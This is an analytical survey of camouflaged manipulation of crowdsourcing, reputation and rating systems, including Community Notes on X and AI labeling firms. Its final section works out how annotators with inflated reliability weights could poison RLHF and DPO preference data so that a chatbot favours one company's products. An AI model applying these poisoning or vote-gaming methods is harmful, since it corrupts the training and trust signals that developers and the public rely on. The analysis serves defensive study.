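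For example, if 100 honest workers label 2,000 items without error and the penalties are split evenly, each worker receives 20 penalties. Five attackers can then spoil at most 200 items, whatever mix of true and false answers they give. If all but one of the attackers lie every time, the limit is 100. Camouflage therefore doubles the limit, but the researchers think the doubling may come from their method of proof and suspect that the lower limit always applies. The limit rises quickly when honest workers make mistakes. If ten of the 100 honest workers make mistakes, the limit is at least 400 items, or 20% of the dataset.

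Removing the workers with the most penalties improved the accuracy of six aggregation methods on five real datasets by 9.8% on average. But this figure uses the best result from removing one to ten workers, and a platform without true labels wouldn't know how many to remove. Across all these choices, the hard version lowered accuracy in about 30% of cases.

### Measuring accuracy when workers collude

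Other proofs aim to estimate workers' accuracies correctly despite attackers. They use the fact that, when errors are independent, the rates at which workers agree reveal how accurate they are. For items with two labels, let a worker's skill be s = 2p − 1, where p is accuracy. Guessing gives a skill of 0 and perfection gives 1. For any two workers:

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = s₁ × s₂

Suppose workers A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products of each pair's skills are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of A's skill. So A's skill is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time, while B is right 80% of the time and C 70%. The platform learns these accuracies without any true labels, as long as it assumes the workers are better than chance.

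Colluding attackers break the formula because they agree more often than their skills predict. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) adds a term for this excess agreement, the covariance between two workers' error probabilities. The covariance is zero for any pair that includes an honest worker whose accuracy is the same on every item. If at least n/2 + 2 of the n workers are honest in this sense and better than chance, only one set of accuracies fits the agreement rates. For example, up to 48 of 100 workers may be attackers. If exactly half the workers are honest, two sets of accuracies can fit equally well, each with a different half as the honest one.

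The guarantee holds against many attackers but needs a lot of data. If the measured agreement rates are off by at most β, the estimated accuracies are off by at most a constant times β^(1/4). The bound β is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of shared items, so halving the guaranteed error takes 256 times as many items. The actual error may well be smaller.

Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, handle the more common case in which many pairs of workers have no items in common. A table of all the products s₁ × s₂ is a rank-one matrix, meaning that one list of skills determines every entry. Their method fills in the list from the entries the platform can measure:

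1. Divide each product involving a worker by the other person's current estimated skill. This gives one estimate of the worker's skill per coworker.
2. Drop the F highest and F lowest estimates and average the rest.
3. Repeat for all workers until the skills settle.

The method recovers the honest workers' skills if and only if the network of shared items is (2F + 1)-robust, where F is the largest number of attackers that any worker shares items with. This means that for any two separate groups of workers in the network, at least one group has a member with 2F + 1 or more connections outside that group. Attackers therefore cannot cut off part of the honest crowd from the rest.

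On a random network, the percentage of attackers that the theory covers falls as the crowd grows, but very slowly. Ma and Olshevsky put the world's population into their formula and get about 16%, which they consider a realistic minimum. The theorem describes what happens as the crowd becomes infinitely large, so 16% isn't a guarantee for a crowd of 100. In experiments with randomly chosen corrupted workers, the method had the lowest error of those compared on 16 of 17 real datasets, and on some of the large datasets it coped with about half the workers corrupted. Without corrupted workers, other methods were sometimes better.

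These theorems can hold while a camouflaged attacker still does damage. Someone who lies on 2% of items is 98% accurate on average, so even a correct estimate of their accuracy gives them enough weight to outvote four honest workers, as in the earlier example.

Kleindessner and Awasthi suggest counting only the votes of workers without excess agreement. Two accounts that lie about the same 2% of items always agree with each other, while two independent workers of the same accuracy agree 96.1% of the time, so enough data would expose the colluding accounts. A lone attacker would pass the check because it has no accomplice. Honest workers may fail it if some items are hard for everyone.

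The proof also assumes that a worker's answer depends only on the item, so it does not cover attackers who see the other answers and lie where the vote is close, as in the optimized attacks.

### When most workers are dishonest

A small number of trusted answers can remove the need for an honest majority. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a manager who wants to select the best items from a large collection. The crowd rates randomly assigned items, and the manager rates a few. A fraction α of the raters is reliable, and the others may collude and may know how the reliable raters behave.

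Without the manager's ratings, a reliable minority would be impossible to identify, because attackers could form a second group that copies its rating pattern with the items shuffled. That group would praise different items just as consistently. If a quarter of raters are reliable, there can be four such groups, including the reliable one. The algorithm searches for large groups with similar opinions, which is difficult because two raters seldom rate the same item. It then uses the manager's ratings to identify the reliable group.

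Let β be the share of items that the manager wants to select, and ε the acceptable loss in average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The required numbers of ratings are, up to constant factors:

ratings per worker = 1/(βα³ε⁴)

ratings by the manager = ln(1/(αβε))/(βε²)

The number of ratings required from each worker and from the manager doesn't depend on the size of the collection, but both numbers are large. With α = β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 160,000 ratings per worker and about 740 by the manager. Steinhardt and colleagues say the requirement for workers is probably higher than necessary, while the manager's is close to the minimum when reliable raters are scarce.

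The guarantee concerns the average quality of the selection. If the manager selects 1,000 items and ε is 0.1, up to 100 of them could be worthless even though 1,000 perfect ones were available. An attacker who wants to get one particular item into the selection may therefore succeed even when the guarantee holds.

### When the truth arrives later

Some systems learn the right answer after each prediction. For example, a traffic app can later measure how fast cars moved on a road. Such systems can have a guarantee that doesn't depend on how many workers are honest.

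In the weighted majority algorithm, every worker starts with a weight of 1. The system predicts the answer with the most weight behind it, then halves the weight of every worker who was wrong. The lecture notes *learning from experts* give this limit on its mistakes M, where m is the number of mistakes by the best of n workers:

M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

The limit follows from how quickly the total weight shrinks. When the system is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer. Halving that part leaves at most three-quarters of the total, so after M mistakes the total is at most n × (3/4)^M. The best worker, after m mistakes, has a weight of (1/2)^m, which can't exceed the total. Solving for M gives the limit, where 2.41 is 1/log₂(4/3), rounded.

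If the best of 100 workers makes ten mistakes, the system makes at most 40. This holds for any number of rounds, even if the other 99 workers are attackers.

But the theorem doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. Suppose 100 honest workers are each right 80% of the time, and one attacker answers correctly for the first 50 rounds. The average honest worker's weight is then 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so their combined weight is about 0.5. The attacker still has a weight of 1. If the attacker lies in round 51 about the road they care about, the system will usually accept the lie, even if all 100 honest workers agree on the right answer.

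The attacker is now the best worker in the system, with a single mistake. The theorem allows the system up to 18 mistakes by this point, so one successful lie is well within the limit. Under the theorem, a mistake about the important road counts the same as any other.

### Lying when trusted

Two papers study the long-run loss that a malicious expert can cause in a slightly different system. The system has one honest expert, who is right with probability μ, and one malicious expert, who knows the truth. It predicts the weighted average of their answers, and the loss is the distance between that prediction and the truth. Each time an expert is wrong, the system multiplies that expert's weight by a fixed factor below 1.

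Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, show that an attacker who must plan every answer in advance can do little better in the long run than lie every time. The attacker's weight then falls toward zero, and the average loss approaches 1 − μ, the expected loss from relying on the honest expert alone.

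An attacker who adapts can cause more loss. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) proves that the highest average loss such an attacker can cause is above 1 − μ and at most 1 − μ², where μ is the probability that the honest expert is right. If the honest expert is right 80% of the time, that loss is above 20% and at most 36%.

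Their lower limit comes from a simple strategy. The attacker lies when their share of the weight is at its starting level and tells the truth after it has dropped one step. If the starting share is 1/2 and each error halves an expert's weight, the lower share is 1/3. The attacker waits there until the honest expert makes a mistake, which restores the share to 1/2, and then lies again. The average loss is:

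1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(1/2 − 1/3)

With μ = 0.8, this comes to 22.7%. The attacker tells the truth 80% of the time, as often as the honest expert, so long-run accuracy can't distinguish the two. The extra loss arises because the attacker lies when their weight is higher and tells the truth when it is lower.

The best strategy can be more complicated, but an attacker can compute it quickly. The weights depend only on how many more mistakes one expert has made than the other, so the number of situations to consider grows slowly with the number of rounds. Etesami and colleagues show that the computation time for N rounds grows as N³, although the number of possible sequences of answers doubles with every round.

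A platform can remove the attacker's long-run advantage by making the penalties smaller over time. Bayraktar and colleagues multiply the weight of an expert who is wrong in round t by exp(−η), with η = √(8 ln 2/t). The average loss then approaches 1 − μ again. No platform can guarantee less, because the attacker can always cause that much loss by lying in every round.

This guarantee becomes more useful as the number of rounds grows. The proof limits the total extra loss to about 12 over 100 rounds, an average of 12 percentage points per round, and to about 118 over 10,000 rounds, an average of 1.2 points. By round 10,000, a wrong answer reduces an expert's weight by only 2.3%, so a trusted expert who turned malicious then would keep most of their influence for a while, as a seller with a long record does under beta reputation.

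In both papers, the system follows a fixed rule while the attacker optimizes against it. Etesami and colleagues leave for future work the game in which the system also acts strategically, by detecting and removing the attacker.

### Influence that has to be earned

The influence limiter requires attackers to offset their false ratings with useful ones. Resnick and Sami designed it for services that predict which items a user will like (*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, 2008). Each rating from another person changes the prediction. When the user later rates the item, the system can calculate whether that change made the prediction better or worse.

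Every account has a budget that limits how much harm its next rating can do. Helpful ratings add to the budget and harmful ones use it up. To protect against an attacker with n accounts, the system gives each new account a budget of c/n. The harm an account does can exceed the good it has done by at most c/n, so the attacker's net damage is at most c. This limit holds regardless of how many raters are honest.

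In a simplified example, c is 1, n is 100, and a helpful rating raises an account's budget by as much as a harmful one would lower it. An account starts with a budget of 0.01. Each helpful rating doubles the budget, so it is 0.02 after the first, 0.04 after the second, and 1.28 after the seventh. If 1 is the most harm a rating can do to one prediction, the account then has full influence.

During those seven ratings, the system partly ignores a person who may be completely honest. The guarantee requires this loss of information, which grows only with the logarithm of n/c because each doubling of n requires one more doubling of the budget. Resnick and Sami also prove that every system with the same protection has to discard information at this rate in the worst case. A new expert and a lucky guesser look alike at first, so the system can't give influence to one without giving it to the other.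 If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a fully protected system has to ignore honest raters altogether. The loss is also large in crowds where most people give only a few ratings, because they never gain much influence.

The limiter doesn't prevent a camouflaged attack on a single item. With a budget of 1.28, the attacker in the example can spoil one prediction completely. The net damage is at most 0.01 because the seven helpful ratings improved other predictions by 1.27, but an attacker who cares only about the spoiled prediction has still succeeded. Resnick and Sami chose to limit net damage so that good raters could gain influence over time, which a fixed limit per item would prevent.

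The guarantee also covers only the immediate effect of a rating. An attacker might use one rating to distort the system's results for later items, and the limiter doesn't count that harm against the account. The limiter also needs reliable feedback, which a recommender gets from its users but a labeling platform has to buy from experts.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* gives a related protocol for communities whose members decide whether to interact with one another. In the worst case, a user's total loss grows more slowly than the number of interactions, so the average loss per interaction shrinks over time. This guarantee also limits only the total, so one very damaging betrayal could account for much of the loss.

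### A guarantee for a single item

A platform can limit the risk to any particular item if it assigns work at random, doesn't let workers skip tasks, and counts all votes equally. Suppose attackers hold 5% of the accounts and always lie about the item they want to corrupt, while honest workers are right 80% of the time. A randomly chosen worker then gives a wrong answer on that item with probability 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05, or 24%, no matter how the attackers behave on other items.

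The table compares this with log-odds weights when the attackers have earned an estimated accuracy of 98%. It shows the probability that the targeted item gets the wrong label.

| Answers per item | No attackers | Attackers, equal votes | Attackers, log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 19% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

With equal votes and 15 answers, the attackers have little chance of corrupting the item they chose, and no disguise improves that chance. Weighting the votes makes the same item about six times as likely to be wrong. The calculation relies on the attackers having only 5% of the accounts, so it fails if they can open new ones freely. It also fails on a navigation app, where all the attackers can report on the same road.

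Even 1.3% may be too high for a very important item, and audits can't easily deter an attack on one. If corrupting the item is worth 1,000 to an attacker whose reputation is worth 45, the platform would have to audit it more than 96% of the time and may as well have an expert label it.

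## Has this kind of manipulation been seen in deployed systems?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed camouflaged attack on a truth inference system in commercial use. The closest evidence comes from Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking program on the social network X. Researchers have simulated attacks on its real ratings, and journalists have documented a small group that voted together to hide notes. AI labeling firms have had a lot of fraud, but this is only evidence that outsiders can get in, not that anyone has corrupted labels on purpose.

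### How Community Notes decides what to show

Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula that the algorithm fits to every rating:

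rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is the average over all ratings. Each viewpoint is a single number, which usually corresponds to political orientation. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, with a penalty on large values. The penalty on a note's score is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the algorithm attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can. A note appears only if its score is above 0.40.

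For example, suppose a note has 70 ratings, about the average, from raters of ordinary leniency whose viewpoints are already settled.

| Ratings | Note's score |
|---|---|
| 35 raters at −0.5 and 35 at +0.5, all "helpful" | 0.57 |
| 35 at −0.5 "helpful", 35 at +0.5 "not helpful" | 0.14 |
| 70 at −0.5, all "helpful" | 0.28 |
| The same 70, plus four at +0.4, all "helpful" | 0.42 |

Seventy supporters from one side don't get the note over the threshold, but four more votes from accounts that seem to hold the opposite view do. An attacker therefore gains most from accounts that seem to disagree with the note's existing supporters.

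When Community Notes was still called Birdwatch, Twitter also required raters to have a verified phone number and at least six months on the platform, and new contributors had to build a good record of rating other people's notes before they could write their own. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a rater's votes count in the second round of scoring only after ten ratings, and only if at least 66% of their valid ratings matched the note's final status. A rating is valid if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the status was known. Raters therefore earn influence by agreeing with the eventual consensus, as in truth inference.

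This test is pass or fail, so a rater who matches the outcome 99% of the time gets no more votes than one who matches it 70% of the time. That works like a tight cap on weights, but the pass mark is lenient, since two matches make up for about one miss. Ratings on undecided notes don't count toward a rater's score, and 88% of notes stay undecided. If attackers vote down a good note and it stays undecided, their false ratings don't affect their scores.

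### Simulated attacks

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated raters so that they knew which notes were helpful. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, distributed across notes and raters much as they are on X. In the coordinated version of the attack, malicious raters voted against helpful notes with one political slant and rated everything else honestly, which makes it a camouflaged attack. Given the simulation's settings, about a fifth of the notes were targets.

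The attack began to affect results when about 5% of raters were malicious. At 20%, the algorithm published almost none of the helpful notes on the targeted side, while helpful notes on the other side appeared as often as before. When honest raters were polarized or preferred notes from one side, 5% malicious raters were sometimes enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

Truong and colleagues also tested malicious raters who voted against all helpful notes without coordinating. The helpfulness filter removed most of them when they were few. Once they made up about 12% of raters, the filter stopped working because they had shifted the consensus it compares raters against. Dawid–Skene fails in the same way when attackers start to win votes.

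Twenty percent of X's raters would be about 260,000 accounts, but a group targeting a single note would need far fewer. The simulation assigned raters to notes at random, with an average of 92 ratings per note, so 20% is about 18 votes per note. Real contributors choose what to rate, so a group could target one note with roughly that many accounts. However, real attackers would have to guess how helpful each note was, whereas the simulated ones knew exactly. Without any attackers, the algorithm still left 30% to 40% of helpful notes unpublished, even under baseline conditions.

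### X's own study

The closest thing to a reply from the operator is a paper by Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes. They describe the work by Truong and colleagues as complementary and don't dispute its numbers. Their own attack tries to get a bad note published.

In the first phase, each malicious account rates existing notes as a person with a chosen viewpoint would. The attacker trains a small model to predict a note's score and viewpoint from its text, puts these predictions into the formula above, and picks the rating nearest the result. In a simulation on X's public data, 100 accounts each rated 100 notes and ended up with viewpoints spread from −0.4 to 0.4. In the second phase, accounts from across this range all vote for the target note.

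Fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the threshold if the attacker can have accounts anywhere from −1 to 1. With the narrower range that the simulated accounts actually reached, the figure is 7.0%. Notes already close to the threshold are much easier to push over it, and 27% of all notes below 0.40 could be pushed over from the narrower range. No notes with scores low enough to count as "not helpful" could be pushed over.

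Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" vote can sometimes raise a note's score. If the raters' own values are held fixed, the score is the value at viewpoint zero of a line fitted to the note's ratings. When raters with viewpoints near −0.5 all like a note, a dislike from someone at −1 makes the line steeper and raises its value at zero. An attacker could therefore occasionally help a note while appearing to oppose it.

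The first phase resembles camouflage, because the accounts rate unimportant notes to gain influence over an important one. But these accounts imitate a point of view, and they may have to rate a good note badly to do so. It is also unusually realistic to assume a well-informed attacker here, because X publishes the code and, after 48 hours, every rating. Anyone can therefore get most of the information that attackers were assumed to have in the attacks on labeling platforms.

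These results cover only the core algorithm. X also looks for accounts that vote alike, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" votes from each side. After this research, X added a check that keeps a note from appearing if its score differs too much from the score based only on ratings X had requested. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate, so at a sampling rate of 1% they would need about 100 times as many accounts.

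Most of these safeguards can only stop a note from appearing, so they don't help when an attacker wants to hide one. Detecting coordinated accounts could help, since X can drop their ratings. But in the announcement that Social Media Today quotes, X mentions only preventing such ratings from helping notes reach "helpful" status.

### Five accounts in a British election

The best-documented real case is an attempt to hide Community Notes on X. The news site Indicator identified five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to protect the Conservative Party. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on 84 tweets by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts, and posted notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes with identical wording. An unusually high share of the notes they opposed later disappeared. Indicator calls it possibly the first documented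 case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. It couldn't establish who ran the accounts, and X didn't respond.

This is good evidence of coordination but weaker evidence that five accounts caused the notes to disappear. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that 30.2% of 43,782 displayed notes later disappeared. When a note appears, it attracts a rush of new ratings, many of them negative and from people who disagree with its author. Notes disappeared more often if they were on political posts or on posts by influential users, and a prime minister's tweets during an election fit both descriptions.

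The accounts also did little to disguise themselves. Two were active almost only during the election, and copied text is easy to spot. There is no sign that the accounts rated other notes honestly to build up standing. They look more like a small voting bloc than a camouflaged attack.

A few people can affect many notes without planning to. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, removed the ten most active raters from X's data and reran the algorithm. Of the 152,565 notes that had been displayed, 4,587 (3%) no longer were. The most active raters were also more politically polarized than the rest. This isn't evidence of bad faith, but an attacker who took over a few such accounts would have a lot of influence.

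Other claims of manipulation are less well supported. In February 2025, Elon Musk wrote that governments and the media were gaming Community Notes, but he gave no evidence, according to Columbia Journalism Review. ActiveFence's *Hijacking Community Notes* examined 156 posts that promoted a Russian propaganda network and had notes attached, and found that 12% of the notes supported the propaganda. People who believe the propaganda could have written those notes without coordinating.

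### Fraud at AI labeling firms

Labeling firms pay people in rich countries more than people in poor ones for the same work, which has created a black market in accounts. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover in groups that trade accounts for Outlier, a data-labeling platform owned by Scale AI. One man claimed to set up ten false accounts a day, using other people's identity documents and internet connections that appear to be in the right country. Another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. The reporters paid $100 for an account and never received it, so some of these offers are scams. Outlier told them that it verifies every contributor's identity and investigates suspicious accounts. The market is still large. Briefly's *AI training is booming* mentions at least 100 Facebook groups, about 40 of which had been removed.

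Someone who buys an account to earn a Spanish salary wants to keep it, and one Kenyan worker told AlgorithmWatch that poor work gets accounts suspended, so these workers may well label as carefully as the registered owners would. However, one person could use the same market to obtain many accounts under different names, and most defenses against Sybil workers depend on this being difficult or detectable.

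Spam is more harmful to the data but even less strategic. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, reports that contributors flooded a Scale AI program with gibberish, false information and AI-generated reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024, and that many still got paid. The program was supposed to have experts train Google's AI. The spammers wanted money for no work and had no reason to care which answers were wrong. But a firm that pays for gibberish would probably also pay for a plausible answer that is deliberately wrong.

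*Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports a third incident, in which Scale AI kept confidential training materials for its clients in Google Docs that anyone could open and, in some cases, edit. An attacker could learn what a project was for by reading them. Editing a project's instructions might do more damage than any number of false accounts, because honest workers would all make the same mistake and no weighting method could correct it. There is no evidence that anyone did this.

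### What the honest work costs

An attacker who needs a certain accuracy has to give enough honest answers to offset each lie. The table assumes that the platform detects every lie, that the attacker makes no other mistakes, and that each label takes a minute. It uses $35 an hour, the rate that a seller of Outlier accounts claimed, so the dollar amounts are rough.

| Record | Honest labels per lie | Worth in votes of 70% accurate workers | Working time per lie | Wages received per lie |
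|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 2.6 | 10 minutes | $6 |
| 98% | 49 | 4.6 | 50 minutes | $29 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 8.2 | 16.7 hours | $583 |

The last column shows the attacker's income. The platform pays for the honest labels as well as the false one, so building a good record takes time but earns money. The attacker can also hire someone else to do the work. Workers in the account market accept 40% to 50% of the earnings, so an attacker who hires one at 50% to keep up a 98% record still collects about $15 per false label. The attacker's main expenses are the accounts, for which sellers asked between $25 and $100, and the risk of losing them.

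Successful lies count as correct answers, so the attacker may need fewer honest labels than the table shows. But random assignment can raise that number. If only one item in 1,000 is a target and workers can't choose their items, an account will give about 999 honest labels per lie, whether or not it needs that many. For an attacker in a hurry, the delay may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

Community Notes doesn't pay its raters, so attackers bear the full cost of disguising their accounts. Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note with ten accounts costs $30.50, at $3 a month for each phone number and five cents of labor per vote. This excludes the first phase, which would add $50 if each account first rated 100 notes, as in their simulation, for a total of about $80. Reusing the accounts on other notes lowers the cost per note but gives X more chances to notice that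 they vote together.

### Why a successful attack would be hard to notice

An attack this easy may have happened without anyone reporting it. A labeling platform can't detect a successful lie from its own reliability scores, as explained earlier, and a client who later finds the wrong label will probably assume it was an honest mistake.

Outsiders can't check either, because AI companies seldom publish individual workers' answers and, according to the Dutch research organization SOMO, rarely disclose who does their data work. That is probably why the best-documented case comes from Community Notes, where every rating is public. The lack of confirmed cases at labeling firms is therefore weak evidence that there have been none. Attackers may also have had little reason to disguise their attacks while cruder methods still worked.

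Even public ratings don't reveal why people voted as they did. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a false claim that a candidate had received no votes, which arose from a delay in a news agency's data feed. Contributors wrote more than 50 notes to correct it. The notes got plenty of ratings, but none reached consensus, and party loyalty is enough to explain that. A rater who is accurate about everything except one politician could be a disguised attacker or a sincere supporter, and the ratings would look the same in either case.

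## Can the same attack reach a reward model trained on human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers show annotators a prompt with two responses and ask which is better. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then use reinforcement learning to steer the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. If several annotators judge the same pair, developers usually combine their votes before training the reward model.

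A camouflaged annotator gains extra power over this process only if the developer gives some annotators more weight than others, and most developers don't seem to. According to *PEBS* (2026), the standard method pools everyone's choices and drops the annotators' identities, so an annotator with a good record gets no extra influence. But researchers have begun to propose reliability weights for preference data, for the same reasons they are used in ordinary labeling.

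### Weights in the Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the reward model gives response A a score that is d points higher than response B's, then:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and produces the score. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out, training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. With a weight w for each annotator, it minimizes:

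loss = −Σ w ln P(the choice this annotator made)

The standard method sets every w to 1.

Suppose attackers want a chatbot to recommend one company's products. They supply 20% of the labels on comparisons about that company, and the honest annotators all disagree with them. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the reward model gives the attackers' choice the same lead in every comparison on the topic, so it learns one probability q that this choice is better. The loss is smallest when q equals the attackers' share of the total weight:

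q = (attackers' weight) / (attackers' weight + honest weight)

With equal weights, q is 0.20, and the reward model still scores the honest choice higher. If each attacker instead counts as much as 4.6 honest annotators, the ratio of log-odds weights for 98% and 70% accuracy, the attackers' weight is 0.2 × 4.6, or 0.92, against 0.80 for the honest annotators. This raises q to 0.53, and the learned preference reverses.

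A 53% preference for the attackers' response is weak, but reinforcement learning can amplify it. Training usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the exact optimum, this multiplies the starting model's odds of giving one response instead of another by exp(d/τ), where d is the first response's score lead and τ is the strength of the penalty. A 53% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.14, so with τ = 0.1, the odds of giving the attackers' response instead of the honest one become four times as high. With equal weights, they become about a million times lower. Real training stops short of this optimum but shifts the odds in the same direction.

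At a weight of 4.6, the attackers can reverse the preference only if they supply more than about 18% of the labels on their topic. If they hold 5% of the accounts and the platform assigns work at random, q rises from 0.05 to 0.19, which weakens the honest preference without reversing it. Topics that few annotators can judge, such as questions in a rare language, are probably more vulnerable.

### Earlier methods that weight preferences

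The idea of weighting people who compare things is older than chatbots. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which adds a reliability p for each worker to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(worker picks A) = p × P(A preferred) + (1 − p) × P(B preferred)

A worker with p = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry probabilities, one with p = 0.5 guesses, and one with p = 0 follows them in reverse. The method estimates the scores and the reliabilities together. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* that the method needs a set of known answers for its first reliability estimates and has no theoretical guarantees.

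Crowd-BT is harder to exploit because it doesn't multiply the loss by a weight. The table shows the fitted probability that the attackers' choice is better when the example above is repeated with different attacker shares. Reliabilities are fixed at 98% for the attackers and 70% for the honest annotators.

| Attackers' share of labels on the topic | Equal weights | Weight of 4.6 in the loss | Crowd-BT |
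|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 7% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 16% |
| 20% | 20% | 53% | 33% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 51% |

When the fitted preference is near 50%, a vote under Crowd-BT shifts it in proportion to 2p − 1. An attacker's vote then has 2.4 times the influence of an honest one, instead of 4.6 times, so the attackers need about 29% of the labels to reverse the preference. A developer who wants to weight votes should therefore consider how the weights enter the formula as well as their size.

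*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) brought reliability weights into reinforcement learning from preferences. Its method takes each annotator's weight from the main pattern of agreement among their answers (the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix). If errors are independent and both answers are equally common, these weights are also proportional to 2p − 1. The researchers simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people who compared the movements of virtual robots, mostly with error rates between 15% and 40%. In most cases, robots trained on the weighted votes did better than robots trained on majority votes, especially when the annotators differed a lot in skill.

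The weighting method is also robust to what its inventors call a cartel, a small group that tries to steer the result away from the truth, and can reveal one. Chhan and colleagues use the word for any minority whose feedback consistently differs from the majority's. The method could easily miss a camouflaged group, because it differs from the majority on only one topic.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

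*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct use of Dawid–Skene on language-model preferences. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), prepares data for direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar techniques. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its loss has the Bradley–Terry form, but it scores a response by how much more likely training has made it.

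RGPO works in three steps:

1. It estimates each annotator's reliability. An annotator can choose A, B or a tie, so the method uses a three-by-three table of how often the annotator gives each answer for each true preference. The EM algorithm estimates these tables and the true preferences together, and the annotator's reliability is the average probability of a correct answer across the three cases.
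2. It gives each comparison its most probable label and discards probable ties.
3. It measures how strongly the annotators agree. Votes for A and B count in proportion to reliability, which gives each response a share of the vote. The agreement s is 1 minus the entropy of these shares, so it is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The comparison's training weight is ½(tanh(s) + 1), with the standard setting.

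A camouflaged annotator would benefit mainly from the first two steps. Suppose an attacker with 98% reliability chooses A, while two honest annotators with 70% reliability choose B. Assume that each person's errors are spread evenly over the two wrong answers, and that A, B and a tie are equally likely beforehand. The votes have a probability of 0.98 × 0.15 × 0.15 if A is better and 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.7 if B is better. The odds are 4.5 to 1 for A, so the attacker's false answer becomes the label. A third honest vote for B would narrowly change the label to B.

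The third step reduces the damage but doesn't undo it. This step weights votes by reliability itself rather than by its log-odds, so the attacker has only 41% of the vote. The agreement is close to zero, so the comparison gets a training weight of 0.51, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous one. The language model still trains on the false label, even though most of the vote in this step favors the other response. A developer could catch some of these lies by reviewing the comparisons where the two steps favor different responses.

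Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on human judgments of helpfulness from two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and the part of HelpSteer2 they used has 11,824 comparisons. They trained two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three techniques (DPO, SimPO and IPO), and scored the results in three ways. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 scores, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant. When Llama was trained on MultiPref with DPO, adding RGPO raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gains came with SimPO, which did badly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO.

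Most of the benefit came from the reliability estimates. With only the agreement weights, the Arena-Hard win rate fell to 42.5%, below plain DPO. Part of the improvement may come from discarding ambiguous comparisons, since RGPO labeled 29% of MultiPref as ties, compared with 12% when all votes counted equally. Dropping the comparisons annotators felt least confident about helped less than RGPO did.

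The main experiments used the answers as collected and added no strategic annotators, so they show resistance only to ordinary noise, though Huang and colleagues mention that some annotators may give adversarial labels. The average reliability on MultiPref was only 0.65, and most annotators fell between 0.5 and 0.8, so an attacker could score well above most of them. But to do so, the attacker would have to predict other people's tastes much better than most annotators can, which seems harder than answering a factual question such as whether a picture shows a falcon.

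HelpSteer2 poses a different problem because it doesn't identify its annotators. The researchers used each answer's position in the list as a stand-in, treating all the first answers as one annotator's, all the second answers as another's, and so on. If many people share a position, the method can't give one person's answers more weight for a good record or detect that person's lies.

### Annotators who want influence

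Some annotators may misreport their preferences in order to move the result toward their own views. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study a system that collects feedback in rounds. Each labeler reports a probability that one response is better than the other, and the system takes a weighted average of the reports. It then releases the updated model, learns from customers which response was really better, and adjusts each labeler's weight:

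new weight = old weight × (1 − α × the labeler's average squared error)

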